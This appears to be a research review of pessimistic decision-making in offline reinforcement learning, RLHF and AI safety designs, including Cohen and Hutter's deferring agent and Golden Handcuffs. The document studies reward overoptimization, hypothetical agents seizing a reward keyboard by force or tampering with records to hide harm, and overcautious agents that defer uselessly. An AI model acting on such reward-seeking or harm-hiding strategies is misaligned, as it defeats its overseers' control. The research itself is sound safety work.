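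An agent that can experiment often adds a bonus to the estimated value of an unfamiliar action, because trying the action brings information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline methods instead subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. The designer has to choose the size of this penalty, much as they would choose the radius of an uncertainty set.

### Subtracting a penalty

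*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows that the optimizer's curse is worst when some actions have few trials. Suppose the data contain 400 trials of one action, with an average reward of 1, and one trial of each of 100 other actions, whose true average reward is 0. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the best of the 100 single results will be about 2.5. An agent that picks the action with the highest average in the data will choose that one and earn 0 on average.

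Let Q̂(s,a) be the estimated value of action a in state s, and let u(s,a) be an error bar. With probability at least 1−δ, every estimate is within u(s,a) of the correct value. The pessimistic agent chooses the action with the highest

Q̂(s,a) − u(s,a)

Scoring an action by Q̂ − u is the worst-case rule, because the plausible values run from Q̂ − u to Q̂ + u and the agent uses the lowest. In the example, error bars of 3.5 standard errors cover all 101 actions with 95% confidence. The well-tested action scores 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, and the luckiest of the others scores about 2.5 − 3.5 = −1.0, so the agent correctly chooses the well-tested action.

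Jin and colleagues prove that, when the error bars hold, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of u(s,a) along the path that the best policy takes, on average. For a single decision the proof is one line. If the agent chooses a and the best action is a*, then

true value of a ≥ Q̂(a) − u(a) ≥ Q̂(a*) − u(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2u(a*)

The outer steps hold because the true values lie within the error bars, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred a. In the example, the loss is at most 0.35. The data therefore need to cover only the actions the best policy takes, so poor coverage of bad actions does little harm.

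A pessimistic agent may miss the best policy if that policy relies on rarely recorded actions. Jin and colleagues show that this loss is largely unavoidable in linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. In the hardest cases, no method can do better than theirs except by factors that depend on d and the number of steps H, which can be large. With good coverage, their bound on the loss is of order d^(3/2) · H² / √K for K recorded runs. With 10 features, 100 steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, bringing the bound below 10% of the maximum total reward would take about a billion runs, even with the unspecified constant set to 1 and the logarithmic factor ignored. The penalty also contains an unspecified constant, so a designer cannot calculate its size from the theorem.

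Some excess pessimism comes from how the error bar is calculated. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a penalty proportional to H/√n as overly pessimistic, where H is the number of steps in the task and n is the number of records of the action. This penalty allows for the total later reward to vary over its entire possible range. A penalty based on the variance in the data can be much smaller. For example, its main term is about 20 times smaller in a 100-step task where the total later reward has a standard deviation of 5.

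### The weight in conservative Q-learning

Reliable error bars are hard to get from neural networks. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid them by penalizing actions that the policy takes more often than the data do. They train a network Q(s,a), which estimates the total reward after each action, to minimize

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ · (average squared error in the Bellman equation)

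The weight α sets the strength of the pessimism. If the network could represent any function, setting the derivative to zero shows that each update would subtract

α · ( π(a|s) / D(a|s) − 1 )

where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking the action and D(a|s) is the action's share of the records for that state. An action that the policy takes 90% of the time, but that makes up 10% of the records, gets a penalty of 8α. These penalties accumulate over later steps, like the worst cases in a robust MDP.

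The penalty depends on an action's share of the records, so 10 records out of 100 count the same as 100,000 out of a million. Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty weight, α, makes the policy's estimated value a lower bound on its true value, and that the α required falls as data accumulate. But the α required depends on the least favourable state, often one with few records, so a single α that is large enough for that state will make the agent needlessly cautious in others.

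The penalty was still far better than none. On expert data for a simulated walking robot, conservative Q-learning scored 153.9, while the standard algorithm it builds on scored −0.3. But the penalty was also easy to make too strong. When Kumar and colleagues left out the term for recorded actions, the method underestimated its policy's value by 157 on a hopping task, compared with 7 for the full version. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also calls this simpler penalty too conservative.

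The full version has a similar weakness. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that its performance fell as the random share rose. The formula explains part of this. If the policy always takes the expert's action, the penalty is α when that action makes up half of the records and 9α when it makes up a tenth. (A smaller expert share also leaves the agent less to learn from.)

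Some later methods tried to make the weight adaptive or do without it. *ACL-QL* (2024) trains extra networks to set the weights on the policy's actions and the recorded ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the explicit penalty, but its method scored near zero on large mazes and some robot-hand tasks at every setting tried. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), published six years after the original method, still uses α and tunes it by trying seven values from 0.1 to 10.

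### Choosing the weight without trying the policy

An investor can score any portfolio on held-out returns, because a small investor's holdings don't affect how the market moves. An offline agent can't test a policy this way. Medical records, for example, show what happened after the treatment a doctor gave, but not what would have happened after a different one. A smaller α weakens the pessimism and lets the policy depart further from the records, where they give the least evidence about how well it would work.

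Researchers often avoid this problem by testing each setting in the simulator that stands in for the real world. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains agents to hold buses at stops so that they stay evenly spaced, also tries a method that uses only historical data, ranking policies by the agent's estimate of their value at the end of training. The rank correlation with actual performance was 0.67. If both measures were normally distributed, such a ranking would put about a quarter of pairs of policies in the wrong order. The method may also favour too little caution, because a smaller penalty raises the agent's estimates even when the policy gets worse.

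*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) builds a simulator from the logged data and runs the learning algorithm in it with each setting. The simulator predicts from the most similar recorded cases, so it is least reliable for unfamiliar actions. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with several policies trained under different settings and uses a limited number of real trials to decide which to improve. Real trials are reasonable for a warehouse robot, but less so where one bad trial could be a disaster.

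The weight on a safety cost is also hard to set. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents trained with a fixed weight tended either to exceed the cost limit or to give up too much reward. Its method, which switches between candidate weights during training and favours those that have worked well so far, balanced reward and cost better.

### The KL penalty and uncertainty about rewards

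Developers of language models face a similar choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Here the optimizer's curse takes the form of overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after a while but the quality of the answers falls.

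The usual protection is a KL penalty. The developer maximizes

average reward − λ · KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. The best policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is its reward. Suppose an answer has a probability of 1% under the reference model and a reward one point above all the others. Its probability rises to 2.7% if λ is 1, and to 99.6% if λ is 0.1.

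This penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether or not the reward is in doubt. An unusual answer is penalized even if everyone agrees it is excellent. A flattering answer that the reference model already gives often receives almost no penalty, even if there is good reason to distrust its score. An uncertainty set over rewards instead lowers an answer's value only where plausible reward models disagree. Errors in the transition probabilities matter less here than in a robust MDP, because the next state is the text so far plus the new word.

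Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the two kinds of caution separate roles. They imagine an adversary who can change the developer's beliefs about an answer's reward, at a cost of c times the KL divergence from the original beliefs. The worst case is then

−c · log( average of exp(−r/c) )

A large c gives the average reward, and a c near zero gives the lowest. For example, if eight of ten reward models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at 0, a large c gives a reward of about 0.8 and a c near zero gives a reward of about 0.

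| c | Pessimistic reward | Average − variance/(2c) |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.80 |

The last column uses a common shortcut, which is exact if the beliefs follow a normal distribution. When c is small, the shortcut can give a value below every model's score, which is more pessimistic than the evidence supports. Hahami and colleagues suggest c = λ as a default, though they say the two need not be equal. With this default, relaxing the KL penalty also increases pessimism about rewards. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not test whether the default works well in training.

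### The worst of several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained five small ones to imitate it, each with a different random seed. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between people. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model to maximize one small model's score, the average of the five scores, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the five models.

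When the language model generated up to 12,500 answers and kept the one with the best score, using all five reward models instead of one improved the true score by about 30%, and by about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, averaging the five models' scores still led to overoptimization, but the two pessimistic rules did not.

In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules also needed a KL penalty, but a much smaller one than a single reward model did. A penalty weight (λ) of 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization, with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, λ had to be 0.2, and performance suffered significantly.

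However, five models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and then even the lowest score is too high. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that taking the minimum can work worse than taking the average when the ensemble is too small or its members are too alike. Ensembles also take more memory and computation than a single model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving the reward models a shared network with separate final layers, although sharing most of the network may make the models more likely to make the same mistakes.

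Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for some policies and too cautious for others. They train one reward model to give low scores to the answers it would select, relative to those of a reference policy, while still predicting the human preferences in the data. A larger weight on the prediction error makes the model less pessimistic, because it must fit the data more closely and has less room to lower its scores.

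They tested this on summaries of online posts. When the language model chose the best of several candidates by the pessimistic score, its summaries beat human-written ones 39.2% of the time, up from 32.0% with the ordinary score. Reinforcement learning on the pessimistic score also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the data. The developer therefore doesn't need λ, but still has to choose the weight on the prediction error.

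### Robust preference training

Other methods put the uncertainty set around the preference data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) minimizes the DPO loss under the worst distribution in a KL or Wasserstein ball around the training data, in case future users have different preferences.

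Their KL version gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ means more pessimism. An example whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight at τ = 0.01 and 7.4 times at τ = 0.005. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way and scored it from 0 to 1 on six standard tests.

| Test | DPO | Robust, τ = 0.01 | Robust, τ = 0.005 |
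|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The robust model gained much more than it lost, but multistep reasoning fell by 8 to 10 points out of 100. Lowering τ from 0.01 to the more pessimistic 0.005 improved only mathematics and reduced three other scores. These tests measure skills, so they are indirect evidence about users with different preferences. A smaller experiment changed the preferences directly, from answers that express fear towards answers that express anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the preferences stayed close to those in training, and the robust versions did better as the preferences shifted.

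Robustness may also require more data. In the theory of Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, halving the bound on the estimation error takes four times the data for ordinary DPO and sixteen times for the robust versions. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap.

The designer must also decide which changes to guard against. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) guards against changes in the mix of prompts. *TPO* (2026) also guards against changes in user groups and their preferences, and reports results better than or competitive with those of standard and robust DPO.

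### When the reference model is only an imitation

The KL penalty relies on it being safe to stay close to the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this can be unsafe when the reference model imitates people the developer trusts. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that copies the imitator, and so takes the action 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

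Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each model that fits the records, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward as effectively as it can. The records fit both models equally well because the event has not happened yet. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator gives the reward-seeking model at least about a millionth of the other's weight. An agent that seeks reward in this way after the event has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long it continues.

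More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. To prevent this behaviour, the developer would have to set a tight limit and relax it only extremely slowly as the data grew.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. When its KL divergence from the original model was limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent afterwards added little. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better in 89% of comparisons.

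Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a workable weight λ. When λ was low, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy, and when λ was high, it never learned anything useful. The experiment shows that a limit on the total divergence can permit a lasting and unwanted change in behaviour. It does not confirm the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and Cohen and colleagues say the systems they tested are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

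The proposed remedy applies the worst-case rule to the imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible model of the person. If two models give three possible actions probabilities of (0.70, 0.30, 0) and (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), the imitator uses (0.60, 0.30, 0) and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.10. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an action the person would never take gets a probability of zero, and no finite KL budget allows the agent to take it.

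Computing this imitator exactly is intractable, and in 2024 nobody knew how to approximate it for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step toward an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers the relevant possibilities.

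## How pessimistic must an AI be to be safe, and is it still useful?

Cohen and Hutter designed their 2020 agent to avoid disasters that nobody has described to it. A parameter β sets how pessimistic the agent is, and their main theorem gives an upper bound on the risk of any particular disaster for a given β. A designer can therefore calculate how pessimistic the agent has to be, at least in an idealized setting with unlimited computing power.

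### How the agent decides

The agent starts with a countable collection of world-models. Each is a program that predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's next action and the history so far. The agent gives each model ν a prior weight w(ν), and these weights sum to 1. After every step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observation and reward that followed, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, which gives the posterior weights.

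To build its uncertainty set, the agent takes the models with the highest posterior weights until their total exceeds β. It then applies the worst-case rule to these models. Suppose there are four models and two plans:

| Model | Posterior weight | Reward of the new plan | Reward of the familiar plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.08 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

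With β = 0.85, the set contains A and B, and the agent chooses the new plan because its worst case is 0.8. With β = 0.95, the set also contains C, so the agent chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.99, the set contains all four models and both plans have a worst case of zero, so the agent hands the decision to its mentor.

The agent may also defer when it has an acceptable plan. At each step, it randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour, each according to posterior weights. It defers if the reward the mentor would earn under these two models exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose that, with β at 0.95, the agent's worst-case value is 0.7, the draw gives the mentor a value of 0.9, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers if the random amount is below 0.2, which has a probability of 10%. As the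 possible gain from deferring shrinks, the agent defers less often.

### Why it avoids unprecedented events

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as an agent in a chemical plant opening a certain valve. Let μ be the true world-model, and let μ_E be a model that makes the same predictions as μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

Until someone opens the valve, each update multiplies both models' weights by the same factor, so the ratio c_E = w(μ_E)/w(μ) stays constant. The models outside the uncertainty set have a total weight below 1−β, so μ_E must be in the set whenever its weight is above 1−β. In that case, any plan that opens the valve now has a worst-case value of zero. The agent acts only on a plan with a positive worst-case value and otherwise defers to the mentor, so only the mentor can open the valve first.

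This argument breaks down if the true model loses so much weight that μ_E drops out of the set with it. An unlucky run of observations can make the truth look improbable for a while, but large losses are rare. By an inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls to 1/m of its starting value is at most 1/m. Putting in the loss at which μ_E drops out gives

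probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ))

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter include every world-model that runs within some limit on time and memory, and the theorem covers any event that a program can recognize within a related limit. One such event may be "an action that the mentor would never take". In that case, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take such an action. Cohen and colleagues later sought the same result by limiting the KL divergence from a pessimistic imitator.

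The theorem assumes that the true model is in the collection, and it covers only events that happen as soon as the agent acts. In the forum post introducing his and Hutter's design, Cohen explained that "an action that will probably lead to E" is itself an event, but recognizing it may take much more computation than recognizing E.

### How close to 1 must β be?

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.5, and a program for μ_E needs 20 more bits than a program for μ. If each extra bit halves the prior weight, c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. To keep the risk below 1%, the designer needs

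1−β = 0.01 × 0.5 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000005

So the models left out of the set can have a total weight of only about 5 in a billion.

| Extra bits needed to describe E | c_E | 1−β for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a thousand | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 5 in a billion |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 5 in 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 4 in 10³³ |

Twenty bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a real catastrophe to such an agent, but every extra bit halves the weight the designer can leave out.

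Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w(μ), the true model's prior weight, by letting the mentor act for a long time first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This could increase the weight from an extremely small number to something like 0.5, after which it could at most double. Mentor data cannot raise c_E, because μ and μ_E make identical predictions until E happens.

The 1% is the total risk for all events of up to 20 extra bits, because the argument fails only when the true model loses most of its weight. But the agent treats harmless events the same way as dangerous ones. With the numbers above, μ_E starts inside the set for every unprecedented event of up to 26 extra bits. There can be as many as 67 million such events, and the agent avoids them all, including the useful ones.

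The theorem gives a sufficient β, but a much lower one might prevent some disasters. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent in Oxford whose operators type its rewards on a keyboard. In one world-model, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In another, it depends only on which keys someone presses, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard, by force if necessary. An agent whose set includes both models gives this plan a low worst-case value, because seizing the keyboard would displease the operators. If the satisfaction model has a posterior weight of just over 1%, β = 0.99 is enough to include it in the set.

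Cohen expects this kind of protection to need a much lower β than the theorem requires for a near-guarantee against human extinction. But the keyboard argument is informal, and Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled the matter.

### How long until the agent is useful?

Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β below 1, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and its probability of deferring falls to zero. They do not say how long either takes. They know of no finite-time performance bounds for agents in environments this general, apart from bounds on prediction error. No general limit on lost reward is possible, because some mistakes cannot be undone. A company comparing this agent with a less pessimistic one would want to know how it performs in its first year, but the proofs cover only its eventual performance.

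*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gives finite-time bounds for a related design. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. The agent maximizes ordinary expected reward and hands over to a mentor when its expected value falls to −1 or below. If L is a million, a chance of about two in a million of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this. To ensure that a mentor is always the first to cause E, the designer needs

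L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, and C is an unspecified constant. The true environment's complexity does not appear in this condition, whereas it does affect Cohen and Hutter's bound through w(μ).

The price of a large L appears in the other bounds. The expected number of steps on which the agent defers for safety is at most

L/(1−γ) · ln(1/w(μ))

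where γ is the discount factor. If K(E) + C is 20, then L is about a million. With γ = 0.99 and w(μ) = 0.5, the agent could defer for safety up to 73 million times. Each extra bit of protection doubles this limit.

The agent also hands over to a mentor at random times so that it can learn from the mentor's choices. At step t, it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the schedule works out as follows:

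| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of steps taken by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

The bound on lost reward is even less reassuring. The sum of the squared shortfalls against the best mentor grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T steps, so the average shortfall goes to zero. But the bound also grows with L². With L at a million and a single mentor, it rules out the worst possible performance only after about 10³⁹ steps. The agent could do far better, since the bound is only an upper limit, but the proof guarantees nothing useful over any realistic period.

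Making L too large also delays the agent's use of new actions that turn out to be safe. If L is about a thousand times larger than a certain event requires, the mentors must cause that event 37 times before the agent may cause it. The agent cannot reach an unprecedented outcome that takes superhuman skill unless the mentors can reach it first. *Golden Handcuffs* suggests using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify their safety. The designer would then need a highly capable agent already known to be safe, which is much of what the design was supposed to provide.

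### Would the agent ever act?

In the post introducing the design, Cohen was unsure how useful the agent would be at a β that people could trust. Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it began to act and would be less likely to exceed human performance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, which would make it useless. Shah raised the same doubt about other methods that try to prevent every catastrophe without knowing what people value.

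This objection is compatible with the proof that deferring dies out, because the proof holds β fixed as time goes to infinity. The time deferring takes to die out may grow without bound as β approaches 1.

Even trivial novelties can cause the agent to defer. For example, reaching the millionth step is an unprecedented event with a short description. No action can avoid it, so if the agent's set of models includes one in which this event ends all reward, every plan has a worst case of zero and the mentor must act. The usual reward then refutes that model, but other models predict disaster at other round numbers or the first time some harmless combination of events occurs. An agent with β set for 20-bit disasters may have to avoid millions of such events or defer to the mentor when they occur.

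Cohen and Hutter reply that people often miss patterns in their surroundings, many of which are at least 99% likely to be real given what people have observed. An agent with β = 0.99 would act on these patterns and could outperform a human mentor without trying anything reckless. But the safe β in the earlier example was 0.999999995, so this argument applies to a far less cautious agent than the one in that example.

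For patterns that repeat, the gap is smaller than it looks, because the weight of a wrong hypothesis shrinks exponentially with evidence. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that 80% and 70% are equally likely. It needs about 180 trials to become 99% sure of the right rate, and about 745 to reduce the weight of the wrong one to 5 in a billion. So the agent could still learn a better way to do something the mentor does every day. But no amount of this kind of evidence rules out μ_E for an event that has never happened, so an extreme β limits the agent most where success depends on doing something new.

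Cohen and Hutter also prove that a pessimistic agent can surpass its mentor in a simple case. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 0.5. For any β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, so extreme pessimism does not always reduce the agent to imitation, although both actions here are familiar and harmless.

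The example also shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Let E be the moment when an observer becomes 99% certain that the coin is biased. E would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the agent. If β is high enough for the theorem to cover E, the mentor will usually make the final choice that convinces the observer. The theorem still holds because the agent did not cause E itself. A real agent could also create a situation where a mentor who has always been safe causes a disaster. *Golden Handcuffs* raises the same concern about mentors who inherit the results of the agent's earlier actions.

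There is little experimental evidence. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a test by a team that Cohen advised. Their agent estimated a range of possible values for each action and used a low quantile of that range, instead of keeping a collection of world-models. It learned in a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over an edge meant zero reward forever. The agent gradually stopped asking for help, outperformed its mentor and never fell. But the mentor was easy to outperform because it moved at random apart from avoiding the cliffs.

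Nobody can run the original agent in a complex environment, because it would have to update and plan with an enormous number of models. Cohen (2023), in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, says that such agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty and develops one for a standard statistical model.

### Pessimism about chosen questions

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, proposes that an agent might remain useful if it were pessimistic only about certain things. The post also outlines a more practical training method. An adversary learns a world-model that must fit the data almost as well as the best one but gives the agent as little reward as possible, and the agent trains inside that model. With examples of truths and lies, the designer could make the agent pessimistic about whether it is lying but leave it risk-neutral about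 other questions, such as whether God hates people who travel on certain days.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the worst case only to the probability of harm. They compare the problem to a committee whose members each have a theory that fits the data, but nobody knows which theory is right. A majority vote could overlook the one member who correctly predicts harm. Their safeguard takes the highest probability of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory and blocks the action if it exceeds a chosen limit.

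A threshold α determines which theories count as plausible. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1−δ, α must be below δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With a prior of 0.5 and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.005. The corresponding limit for Cohen and Hutter's agent was 5 in a billion, about a million times smaller.

The difference is the factor c_E. The safeguard needs only the true theory in its set, because that theory predicts harm correctly. Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs μ_E in its set, because the true model may predict high rewards after a disaster that the reward signal fails to register. Protecting against disasters that nobody has identified therefore requires the extreme β.

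To avoid that drawback, someone has to supply information about what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues do not require a written definition, but they leave the source of this information to future work. They also describe how an agent might tamper with the record to hide harm. The safeguard can still block a harmless action if a single plausible but mistaken theory predicts harm.

Designers could also make the misleading models more complex. In the keyboard example, suppose the satisfaction model has 1% of the weight and the keyboard model has 99%. If a design change adds five bits to the keyboard model, its weight falls by a factor of 32 relative to the satisfaction model's. The satisfaction model's share rises to 24%, so a β of about 0.76 is enough to include it, and the agent can ignore many far-fetched models. *Safety cases for Pessimism* recommends looking for such changes, but nobody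 has shown how to make them reliably for an advanced AI.

Cohen's final reply is that over-caution is at least a recoverable failure, since the developer can see that the agent does too little and try again. This works only if the agent can safely do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) notes that capable mentors can be costly or impractical at scale and studies agents that can abstain instead. Abstaining suits a program that recommends treatments to a doctor, but a self-driving car cannot safely abstain in the middle of a motorway.

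### Choosing the degree of caution

Stuart Armstrong argues in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* that there is no principled way to set β. An AI that ignores risk may be disastrous and a completely conservative one is useless, so the best setting lies in between. But performance may drop sharply if caution falls below a certain level in one possible world, or rises above that level in another, and the designer does not know which world is real. In his example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. It should leave the button alone if pressing it launches them, but leaving it alone would be catastrophic if pressing it cancels a launch.

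In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong questions whether an AI should judge plans by a minimum at all. Suppose an AI is unsure which of many variables people care about, and judges each plan by the variable that does worst. If one variable is already negative, the AI would sacrifice almost all the value in the others for a tiny chance of improving it. A weighted average avoids this because it accounts for how much each variable matters. Armstrong argues that if designers have good reason to think a minimum would be safer, they can build that reason into the average and weigh it against other goals.

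The *Golden Handcuffs* agent does roughly this for unprecedented events. It maximizes an ordinary average, and its caution comes from a prior that includes very low rewards. But the designer still has to choose L, and protection still requires giving up more for each extra bit needed to describe the disaster. Averaging makes the trade-off explicit but does not determine how much protection is enough.

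A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that taking the minimum is appropriate against an opponent. Someone who lays landmines to destroy a vehicle puts them where they are worst for the driver, so the driver should plan for the worst arrangement.

Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case over sets of models. Cohen and Hutter assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right, but infra-Bayesianism allows for a world too complex for the agent to model exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent uses probabilities where it has grounds for them and assumes the worst case elsewhere. Its update rule keeps later decisions consistent with earlier plans.

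*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) measures how much reward an agent loses by being this cautious in a game with two options, which pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a risky world, the better-paying option also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The agents do not know which option pays more or whether the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent learns the payoffs in the usual way but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The ordinary Bayesian agents in the table start with a 1% probability of a risky world and choose the option with the higher expected reward.

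| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian | 65% | 609.6 |

Judging from the figures, each run had 100 rounds. An agent that takes the worse option in every round of a safe world loses 40, so the infra-Bayesian agent avoided the better option in almost every round. In risky worlds, it lost far less than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. When Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agent the correct prior of 99%, the two agents performed identically.

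This supports Armstrong's case for averaging when the probabilities are known. The higher-reward option gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent that has learned the payoffs should avoid it once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that knew the true probability would avoid that option above 4% and take it below. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it in both cases, which protects the agent if the designer estimates the probability at 1% when it is actually 99%.

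## Do worst-case decision-makers lose to bolder competitors?

In the safe worlds of Aryal and colleagues' game, the infra-Bayesian agent passed up 0.4 of reward in almost every round, which a bolder rival would have collected. Economists have long asked how such a gap affects investors who compete for the same money. In the 1950s, Milton Friedman and others argued that firms that fail to maximize profits run out of capital. Cootner applied the idea to investors in 1964, arguing that people who forecast better than average accumulate wealth until prices reflect their forecasts. Blume and Easley call this the market selection hypothesis in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

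### A bettor who plans for the worst case

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of their wealth on an event that happens 60% of the time. A win pays the amount of the stake, and a loss forfeits it. A bettor who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth and believes the chance is q stakes 2q − 1 of their wealth, or 20% when q = 0.6. A bettor who considers any chance from 0.55 to 0.65 possible and applies the worst-case rule to the same objective bets as if the chance were 0.55 and stakes 10%.

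| Bettor | Stake | Growth per bet | Typical result of $1 after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over 0.50 to 0.70 | 0% | 0% | $1 |
| Worst case over 0.55 to 0.65 | 10% | 1.50% | $3.4 million |
| Believes 0.60 | 20% | 2.01% | $560 million |
| Believes 0.65 | 30% | 1.47% | $2.5 million |
| Believes 0.70 | 40% | −0.24% | 9 cents |
| Believes 0.80 | 60% | −8.5% | practically nothing |

Growth here is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. The cautious bettor with the narrower set becomes rich but ends up with about 1/160 of the wealth of the bettor who knows the odds. Being too optimistic by the same 0.05 costs almost exactly as much.

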